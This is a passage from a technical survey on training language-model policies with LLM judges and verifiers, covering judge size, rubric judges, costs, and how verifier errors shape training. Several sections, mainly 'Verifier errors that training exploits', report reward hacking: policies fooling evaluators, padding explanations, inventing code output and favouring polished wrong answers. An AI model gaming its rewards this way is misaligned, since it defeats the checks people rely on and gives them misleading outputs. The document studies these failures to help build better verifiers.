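*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a similar design. The study used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the reference evaluator, trained Qwen3 judges between 1.7B and 14B on its scores for general chat, and used GRPO to train three policies. With answer-only judges of every size, the reference score eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak score, as the formulas from 2022 suggest. With reasoning judges of 4B and 8B, the reference score kept rising, though partly because the policies had learned to fool the reference evaluator as well.

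The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the reference evaluator's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. When they skipped the imitation stage, the policies trained with those judges collapsed, as they had with answer-only judges. The creative-writing study had no imitation stage, and its reference evaluator produced no written reasoning to imitate.

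This difference in training barely showed in static accuracy. Agreement with the reference evaluator was 85.9 for the 4B judge that had imitated the reasoning and 85.1 for the 4B judge that had not. An answer-only 14B judge scored higher than both, at 87.8, but the policies trained with it did worse on the reference score than those trained with the 4B judge that had imitated the reasoning.

The runs also differed in length. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The creative-writing runs lasted about 460 steps, which would have been too few to see such a change.

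How much a judge writes is a separate choice from its parameter count. Liu and colleagues trained three 8B judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Their agreement scores were 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively, and the policies trained with the judge that reasoned longest got the highest reference scores. A small judge that writes a thousand tokens per answer can easily be slower than a larger one that writes a single letter.

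### When a larger reward model paid off

Larger reward models helped most consistently when developers used one family and one recipe, trained for a long time, and started from a small reward model. The first increases in size often brought the largest gains. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) used Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes as judges to reward a 7B policy that was learning when to use image tools. On a benchmark that tests finding details in pictures, the policy scored 69.1 before training and 80.1, 85.9, 88.0 and 90.1 after training with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B judges. Moving from the 7B to the 14B judge added 5.8 points, while moving from 32B to 72B added 2.1.

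The gains levelled off more sharply in *RANGER* (2026), which used Mistral models as judges to reward an agent for finding relevant paths through a graph of documents. With an 8B judge, the agent performed worse than an existing baseline. A 24B judge improved it greatly, and a 128B judge added very little more. The three judges come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. The 8B judge also gave the highest scores and the 128B judge the lowest, which suggests that the smallest one often rewarded bad paths.

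A reward model built with a better method can train a better policy than a much larger reward model can. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that receive extra pre-training and compare each answer with a reference answer. A policy trained with the 7B version did 6.7% better across 20 benchmarks than one trained with a conventional 72B reward model. The reference answers gave the 7B model information that the 72B model lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra pre-training. With the new method, moving from 1.8B to 7B still brought substantial gains.

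The verifier's task can matter as much as its size. In *ACE-RL* (2025), a 1.5B policy scored 59.6 on a writing benchmark when a 4B judge rated whole answers during training, and 61.3 when an 8B judge did. When the judge instead checked whether each answer met a list of constraints, the policy scored 71.3 with the 4B model and 75.7 with the 8B model, so the larger model helped more when the task was better defined.

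### What a comparison of sizes has to hold fixed

A developer deciding whether a larger reward model is worth its cost should train both sizes on the same comparisons, from the same generation of base models, through the same stages, because two versions of one model family can differ in more than size. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model built on Qwen3-14B scored 46.4 on RewardBench with its input formatted for reasoning mode and 91.7 with that mode off. A comparison using reasoning mode would have made the 14B model look far worse than a 7B one for a reason unrelated to capacity.

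The judges should also share an output format, since the better size for a judge that writes out its reasoning may differ from the better size for one that only answers. Comparing a small reasoning judge with a large answer-only one is a legitimate way to choose between those two, but it won't isolate the effect of size. The relation between the reward model's base model and the policy also matters, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch could cancel the benefit of a better reward model.

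Each reward model size needs its own training settings, tuned with an equal budget, because settings developed for a large model can make a small one unstable. Their effect can be very large. In the creative-writing study, weakening the DPO penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the peak rating from about 380 to 1122, several times the estimated gain from doubling the judge's size.

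Training length is the easiest condition to overlook, but it matters because the ranking of two candidates can change during a run. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with each of two judges, a reasoning judge they had trained and the same model before that training. The trained judge's policy reached a rating of 803 at step 320, while the other policy peaked at 542. By step 460 the first policy had fallen to 501 and was behind the second, so which judge looks better depends on whether they are compared at the peak or at the end. Developers should therefore record the reference score throughout the run, choose the stopping point by a rule fixed in advance, and compare candidates there on prompts they did not use to choose it.

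## Rubric-based training with smaller and larger judges

When judges score answers against rubrics, a larger judge doesn't reliably train a better policy. In two comparisons of Qwen3 judges, a 1.7B judge trained the best policy, and in a third experiment a 32B judge did as well as a 235B judge. One likely reason is that a rubric specifies what to look for, so the judge needs less knowledge of its own. But most of the gaps are small and few of the experiments included repeated training runs, so the evidence that a small judge can be good enough is stronger than the evidence that it is better than a large one.

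### Three ways to read a judgement

A small model may contain more information about an answer than its written verdict reveals. Xie and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, which judged one rubric criterion at a time. They read each judgement in three ways:

- Written verdict: the judge generates a 1 if the answer meets the criterion and a 0 if it doesn't.
- Yes/No probabilities: the prompt ends just before the verdict, and a program reads how likely the model is to continue with "Yes" or "No". The score is σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No)), so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75.
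- Classifier: each layer of a language model represents the text as lists of numbers called hidden states. A small linear classifier takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Training changes only the classifier, while the language model stays as it was.

The static test had 300 science questions with two answers each, and GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for every criterion. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for criteria that the answers met and criteria they didn't, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

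| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Scores rose with size in all three columns, but the 0.6B model with a classifier scored far higher than the 8B model with written verdicts. When the 1.7B model wrote its verdicts, its main error was being too lenient. It wrongly accepted 33.7% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.2%, compared with 6.7% and 9.0% for the classifier. For example, one question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and a criterion required the answer to explain that mass turns into energy. The answer named hydrogen fusion without explaining this, but the written verdict marked the criterion as met.

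The comparison favours the classifier, because it learned from GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 questions while the other two methods had no training. Much of its advantage comes from those labels. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its written-verdict score rose from 0.443 to 0.708. On a second test set, with general prompts and six criteria per rubric, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts were 90.2% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the classifier on the original model.

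The classifier doesn't need many labels. It reached 0.767 with labels for 50 questions and 0.805 with labels for 100. But it is less reliable on unfamiliar answers, which is a concern for training because the policy's answers keep changing. The 1.7B classifier's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to the test.

A developer without labels can still change the judge's output format. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, training on ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were no more accurate. Ratings may have worked better because they produced fewer ties, but 10 wins out of 16 is weak evidence that they are better at all. If the formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would win at least 10 about 23%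 of the time.

### Training with classifier judges of four sizes

Xie and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts, changing only the judge. GPT-4o graded the trained policies against the rubrics of 100 other prompts.

| Judge used in training | Policy's rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B classifier | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
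| 1.7B classifier | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B classifier | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B classifier | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every judge produced a large improvement, but the 8B classifier, the most accurate in the static test, led to the worst trained policy. The order of the others is uncertain. If we treat the scores as independent, the 1.7B classifier leads both the 4B classifier and the 8B written-verdict judge by only about one standard error. It leads the 8B classifier by about 2.7 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test prompts. However, that is the largest of the ten gaps among the five trained policies. Xie and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

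The 1.7B classifier may have beaten the 8B written-verdict judge because GPT-4o both labelled the 500 answers used to build the classifier and graded the final policies. The classifier could therefore have steered the policy towards answers that GPT-4o in particular rates highly, while the written-verdict judge had not been trained on those labels. Fine-tuning the 8B judge on the same labels would make the comparison fairer.

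Most of the improvement over the untrained policy seems real. In a blind comparison by a member of the research team, the policy trained with the 1.7B classifier won on 72 of 100 prompts and the untrained policy on 6. The trained policy's accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA Diamond also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check compared it with policies trained with other judges.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, training with a 20B judge often produced a better policy than training with a 3B one, so the ranking of the four classifiers is not a general rule.

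### Why the 8B classifier may have failed

Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B classifier gave nearly every answer full marks, which left GRPO with little to learn from. For each judge, they examined eight groups of four answers saved at step 800 of training.

| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B classifier | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
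| 8B classifier | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it still produces updates from scores that differ by only 0.0005. The division also amplifies noise, and differences this small may be mostly noise.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Eight groups are a small sample, and there are no such figures for the 0.6B and 4B classifiers, so it is unclear whether saturation also explains why they trained lower-scoring policies than the 1.7B classifier did. Step 800 is also late in the run, so the saturated scores could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The policy may have learned to write answers that the 8B classifier accepts regardless of quality. One answer from that policy repeated the text that normally opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Measuring the spread of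 scores on answers from the untrained policy would help distinguish these explanations.

The problem could also come from how the classifier was trained. A larger model has longer hidden states, which give the classifier more weights to fit. With few labels, this can make the classifier's probabilities too extreme. If that happened here, the 8B model's judgement may be fine, and a stronger penalty on large classifier weights might solve the problem.

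### Rubrics that do part of the judge's work

A rubric can make judging easier by including facts that the judge would otherwise have to work out. In *EvoLM*, a model learns to write such rubrics for one particular judge, which stays fixed throughout training. The same 8B model is both the policy and the rubric generator, and training switches between the two roles every 50 steps. To train the rubric generator, the judge uses its rubric to score a recent answer from the policy and an older one, which the method assumes is worse. The more the rubric widens the gap in favour of the recent answer, the higher its reward.

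One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the model's rubric had five equally weighted criteria, including whether the answer used a correct method to find the maximum. After training, 80% of the weight was on whether the answer was 144, which a judge can check even if it can't solve the problem.

*EvoLM* repeated the training with Qwen3 judges of six sizes. The table shows each judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 with its trained rubrics, and the policy's average score on 12 benchmarks. The last two columns, calculated here from the published scores, separate the two coding benchmarks from the other ten.

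| Judge | Judge's accuracy (%) | Policy, all 12 | Policy, coding | Policy, other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 66.7 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 67.9 |

The 32B judge was three times as accurate as the 0.6B judge, but the policies trained with them were almost equally good. The policy trained with the 1.7B judge ranked first only because of its coding results. On the other ten benchmarks, the 32B judge's policy was slightly ahead, and all six policies were within 1.2 points of each other.

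The coding scores also varied a lot for reasons unrelated to judge size. With the 1.7B judge, changing only how the rubric generator was prompted and rewarded moved the policy's score on HumanEval+, one of the two coding benchmarks, between 71.9 and 88.8, a wider range than across all six judges (72.3 to 86.2). *EvoLM* also used the 1.7B judge by default when testing other settings, such as how often training switches roles, so the final settings may suit that judge better than the larger ones.

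Another explanation in *EvoLM* is that larger judges handle vague criteria better, so the rubric generator has less need to be precise. If so, a small judge has an advantage only while the rubrics are still adapting to it, and the result may not carry over to fixed rubrics. An 8B judge did apply the finished rubrics more accurately than the 1.7B judge they were written for (62.4% against 46.0% on RewardBench 2), but *EvoLM* didn't test whether the 8B judge would also train a better policy with them.

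Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, compared judges using fixed rubrics. Their method first rewrites open-ended prompts as specific scenarios. A language model then compares a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turns the differences into criteria that contain the facts needed for grading. For example, a criterion would require the answer to say that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, rather than just requiring a scientifically accurate explanation.

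Researchers trained a 32B policy with each of three judges, using the same prompts and rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the judges and also evaluated the policies. PLawBench is a Chinese benchmark of legal reasoning.

| Judge used in training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
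| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The judges' results differed by at most 1.9 points on any benchmark, too little to rank them. The policy trained with Sonnet 4.6 gained no visible advantage from being evaluated by the same model.

The Qwen3-235B judge is a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, so the dense Qwen 32B judge does about 45% more arithmetic per token. The 32B judge needs far less memory, but the result is weak evidence about whether a 1.7B or 8B judge could replace it.

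Judges with opposite biases produced similar policies in this experiment. On 100 criteria with human labels, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected one, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. GRPO may cancel part of these biases, because a judge that is equally strict with every answer in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

The prompts and rubrics had a larger effect than the judge. In a separate comparison, the policy scored 76.5 on ArenaHard's hard prompts with the full method. The score fell to 71.1 when the rubric generator didn't see the policy's answers, and to 67.1 when the method improved only the wording of the prompts without making them more specific.

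A badly rewritten prompt can leave no useful signal for any judge. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite turned this into a question about the upper limit in a particular medical guideline, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote a scenario in which a doctor must interpret an athlete's test result, and 10 of its 13 criteria distinguished between the policy's answers.

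### Five judges with the same rubrics

The choice of judge can still matter when the rubrics stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts with each of five general-purpose judges, and later with GPT-4o. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating. They tested the trained models on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with their own rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

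Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, grade most of the policies again. They also tested some policies on 1,000 of the prompts with answers limited to 1,024 tokens (about 4,000 characters), compared with 8,192 tokens in the main test.

| Judge used in training | Total parameters | Main test | Main test, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Test with short limit | Answers that reached the short limit (%) |
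|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.257 | – | 0.266 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | not public | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 0.322 | – | 0.208 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 0.335 | 0.285 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 0.338 | 0.332 | 0.317 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not public | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.296 | 42.9 |

In the main test, the gap between the policies trained with the best and worst judges was 0.043, slightly more than the gain from training with the worst judge. Judge size does not explain the ranking. Among the three judges with known sizes, training with the middle-sized one produced the worst policy, and GPT-4o did no better than the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

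Under the second grader, however, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest judge of known size, had a clear lead over the other single judges. Scores fell the most for the policies trained with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that they had learned habits that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The evidence against choosing judges by size is therefore weaker than the main test implies, though three judges of known size from three families couldn't establish a trend in either direction.

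The best judge for medicine was not clearly the best for science. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with science prompts and averaged five training runs per judge, the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest on GPQA Diamond, at 0.345 compared with 0.400 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini. The two scored almost the same (38.0% and 38.4%) in another test, which averaged over ten orders of the answer options but used only one trained policy per judge.

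The limit on answer length had an even larger effect on the ranking. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the policy learned to write such long answers that the short limit cut off 97% of them. It scored below the untrained model under that limit, but well above it when given room to finish. The policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote shorter answers and ranked second of four under the short limit, but last in the main test. Developers should therefore compare judges at the length limit their users will face.

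Penalising length during training can work better than replacing the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score under the short limit from 0.296 to 0.314.

### Combining two judges and dropping disagreements

Averaging the ratings of two judges didn't produce a better policy than using the stronger judge alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the average trained a policy that scored 0.307, between the results for the separate judges. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a method that gives confident judges more weight and ignores answers on which the judges strongly disagree:

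1. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5. A program reads the probability the judge gives to each rating and calculates the expected rating and its variance.
2. The reward is the weighted average of the two expected ratings, divided by 5. Each judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance), so a judge that is torn between several ratings counts for less.
3. If the ratings differ by more than a threshold, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it keeps in the group. The answer's GRPO advantage is then zero.

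Suppose the first judge gives a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. The second judge gives ratings of 2 and 4 equal probability, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.7, compared with a plain average of 3.55. The answer counts because the two expected ratings differ by 1.1 points, which is below the threshold of 1.2 that worked best for medicine.

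| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, disagreements with DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped | 0.342 |
| Both judges, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both judges, whole-number ratings, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| Both judges, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The policy trained with the full method scored highest with both graders. GLM-5.3-Flash scored it 0.355, compared with 0.332 for the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. But dropping disagreements didn't always help, and with whole-number ratings it produced a worse policy than using either judge alone.

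The threshold results suggest that chance may have played a large part. On half of the HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 0.365 with a threshold of 1.2 points, 0.235 with 1.0, 0.337 with 1.4, and 0.331 when no answers were dropped. Moving the threshold by 0.2 points seems unlikely to lower the score by 0.13. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and the HealthBench confidence intervals don't include it because they cover only the choice of prompts. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues did train each policy five times, the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not significant.

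Dropping answers the judges disagree on can also discard useful corrections. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, the method dropped 25% of answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given nearly all of them the higher rating. One answer argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric explicitly required the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and the DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. The DeepSeek judge was right, but the policy received no penalty for the mistake because the answer was dropped.

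More judges don't necessarily help if they are weak. When *EvoLM* replaced its 1.7B judge with a panel of five judges between 1B and 4B, the policy's average fell from 69.3 to between 66.2 and 67.7, depending on the method for combining the judges' scores.

### How much time and money the judges used

A smaller judge reduces judging time much more than total training time. Up to step 800 in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, judging took 2.33 hours with the 1.7B classifier and 24.98 hours, 10.7 times as long, with the 8B written-verdict judge. The 8B model has only 4.7 times as many parameters, so part of the saving probably comes from the classifier not generating text. On a sample of 385 criteria, the classifier took 0.08 seconds per criterion and the written-verdict judge took 1.28 seconds.

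The whole run took 8 hours 52 minutes with the classifier and 11 hours 12 minutes with the written-verdict judge, a saving of only 21%. Many judge calls ran at the same time, and generating answers and updating the policy took the same amount of work in both runs. The classifier also needed GPT-4o's labels for 500 answers, but these cost about $2.43 and could be reused in later runs.

For judges that run on a provider's servers, the price per call matters more. Liu and colleagues scored 6,400 answers in each medical training run, which cost $18.42 with GPT-4o and $4.46 with their two-judge method ($3.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini). At the same prices per answer, a run with 256,000 answers would cost about $740 with GPT-4o and $40 with GPT-4o-mini.

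A cheaper judge can also make a longer rubric affordable. Zhang and colleagues used one judge call per criterion when they trained a shopping assistant. With only prompt-specific criteria, the assistant invented 29.5% of its product identifiers. Adding five general criteria reduced this to 7.7%, and adding 13 more reduced it to 5.5%. They left out those 13 in their main shopping experiments to limit the number of calls.

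## Verifier errors that training exploits

Two verifiers with the same error rates on a fixed test can train very different policies. Random errors mostly slow training down. Errors that depend on something the policy controls, such as the form of an answer, can do much more damage, because training makes any high-scoring answer more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score by exploiting the verifier's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

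### Random errors

Let r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a false positive rate FP and rejects correct ones at a false negative rate FN, and nothing else about an answer affects the chance of an error. A wrong answer then earns FP on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FN. A single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = FP + J × r*, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

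This is Youden's J again, since 1 − FN is the true positive rate.

With FP = 0.10 and FN = 0.20, J is 0.70. Wrong answers receive 0.10 on average and correct ones 0.80, so a policy that is right 40% of the time averages 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.38. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which is close to 0.38 in a large group. That leaves +0.42 for a correct answer and −0.28 for a wrong one, compared with +0.60 and −0.40 under a perfect verifier. The constant 0.10 cancels out, and both values are 70% of what a perfect verifier would give.

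GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is then J divided by that standard deviation. In the example, the gap is 1.44, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier.

Their analysis predicts that a policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They tested this by training a 3B Qwen2.5 model on Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of a unit-test checker. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

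| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results fit the prediction. In theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, but these runs were too short to confirm that. With a KL penalty, even the theory predicts lower final accuracy.

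At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) cites an experiment on school maths that found the opposite. The policy's starting accuracy may explain the difference. At 12.8% accuracy, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. At 80% accuracy, the gaps are 0.70 and 1.26 respectively. Random false positives therefore slow learning more than random false negatives do on hard tasks, and less on easy ones.

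How verifier errors cluster also affects how much they harm training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B Qwen3 model on simple Python problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one point of training with correct rewards, although the 95% interval allows a loss of almost three points. Reversing a group turns each advantage A into −A, so at a rate p the average update is (1 − 2p)A, which points in the right direction if p is below one half. Flipping individual test results did more harm at the same rate. With 10% flipped, the best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 for reversed groups and 0.900 without noise.

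Policies also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Now suppose that a verifier has the same average error rates but accepts 90% of wrong answers that have tidy headings and a confident conclusion. These answers earn an average reward of 0.90. The policy that is right 40% of the time earns 0.38, and even a policy that was always right would earn only 0.80. After subtracting the group's average, a polished wrong answer gets about +0.52 and a correct one +0.42, so training favours polished wrong answers over correct ones.

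A fixed test would barely reveal the problem. Out of 1,000 test answers, 400 might be correct and 600 wrong, with 10 of the wrong ones polished. The verifier makes 80 false rejections and 60 false acceptances, so its static accuracy is 86.0%. Only 9 of the 140 errors involve polished answers, and fixing all nine would raise accuracy to 86.9%. But if training continues until every wrong answer is polished, the same verifier's false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and J falls from 0.70 to −0.10.

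In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. Training with the unmodified checker raised both models they tested, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, from about 20% correct to 90%. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

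Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every answer earned full reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, training plateaued if the word was a polite opening, because the policy could add it to correct solutions, but collapsed if the word was associated with programming, because the policy began to write imitation code and invent the code's output.

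In a further test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer errors, but the policies trained with it were worse, probably because it pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Training doesn't exploit every weakness in a verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that word patterns that were rare at the start and usually came with wrong answers tended to disappear before they could do harm. In the polished-answer example, only about 8% of groups of eight would contain a polished wrong answer at first. So how often the policy already produces an error matters as much as whether the verifier accepts it.

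Verifier errors also do more harm when the same mistake works on many prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. One repair removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every prompt, and another removed the same number of errors scattered across prompts. After training, the model was 98.7% accurate with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but the mechanism is general because an update that rewards a habit on one prompt also strengthens it on others.

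Naturally occurring errors can be less harmful than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the share of false positives did not grow during training on weak unit tests, although almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

### An experiment with exact true rewards

Most studies of reward hacking have to estimate the true reward with another model or a stronger set of tests. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where a program can calculate it exactly. The model being trained explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can list every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision.

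The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites. If three features determine the decision and an explanation cites exactly those three, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, its recall is still 1 but its precision is 3/8, so its score falls to 0.55. Penalties also apply for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

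Arunkumar and colleagues then made several flawed verifiers. One checked only the decision, not the reasons. Another, the sufficiency proxy, checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it could not detect padding. A third measured recall alone, and others added random errors to the list of cited features.

Before training, they audited each verifier on explanations of known quality, including partial, padded and irrelevant ones. Selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting half. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. They then trained a 4B policy with each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

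| Verifier used in training | Selection error before training | True reward after training | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| 5% random errors per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% random errors per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
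| 30% random errors per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |

The decision-only verifier was no better than chance at ranking explanations, yet training with it barely changed the policy. Almost every answer had the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

The sufficiency proxy and the recall-only verifier scored too high, and the policy learned to exploit them by citing more features. In one run with the sufficiency proxy, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true reward fell to 0.667. The verifiers with random errors scored too low, and the policies trained with them did not learn to do this.

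Downward errors also reduced the true reward. An error rate of 15% per feature, which corrupts about 80% of all judgements, reduced it almost as much as the sufficiency proxy did. Upward errors were worse only when compared at the same selection error, where they did about 2.3 times as much damage after adjusting for steps with no signal.

In a second implementation, the sufficiency proxy again did damage in all ten runs. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original, and was clearly above zero in seven runs. The direction of the damage can therefore be predicted from the audit, but not its size. The policies had at most about 4 billion parameters and did only one kind of task, so the audit needs testing on larger policies and other kinds of task.

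A language-model judge did well in the same experiment. Its selection error was 0.090, and it scored slightly too low on average. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, about as good as the policy trained with the exact verifier.

### Where the wider evidence agrees and conflicts

Across the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the kind of error a verifier made usually mattered more than how often it erred. They also found that rules that match answers against a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Exceptions include a 7B reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

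Some studies conclude that imperfect rewards are good enough and others conclude that noisy data is destructive, but they tested different kinds of noise. The first group flipped rewards at random. The second used the model's own wrong answers as answer keys, which rewards the model for repeating its mistakes.

Whether to minimise false positives first or to maximise J is still an open question. Gupta and Joshi attribute the advice to minimise false positives first to Plesner and colleagues, who say in the current version of their paper that their experiment can't settle the question. The polished-answer example suggests a practical compromise of using J for errors that look random and treating any false positive the policy can reproduce as a separate problem.

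The evidence also depends heavily on one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In one of them, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier works, and a short run with random rewards is a useful control.

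### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

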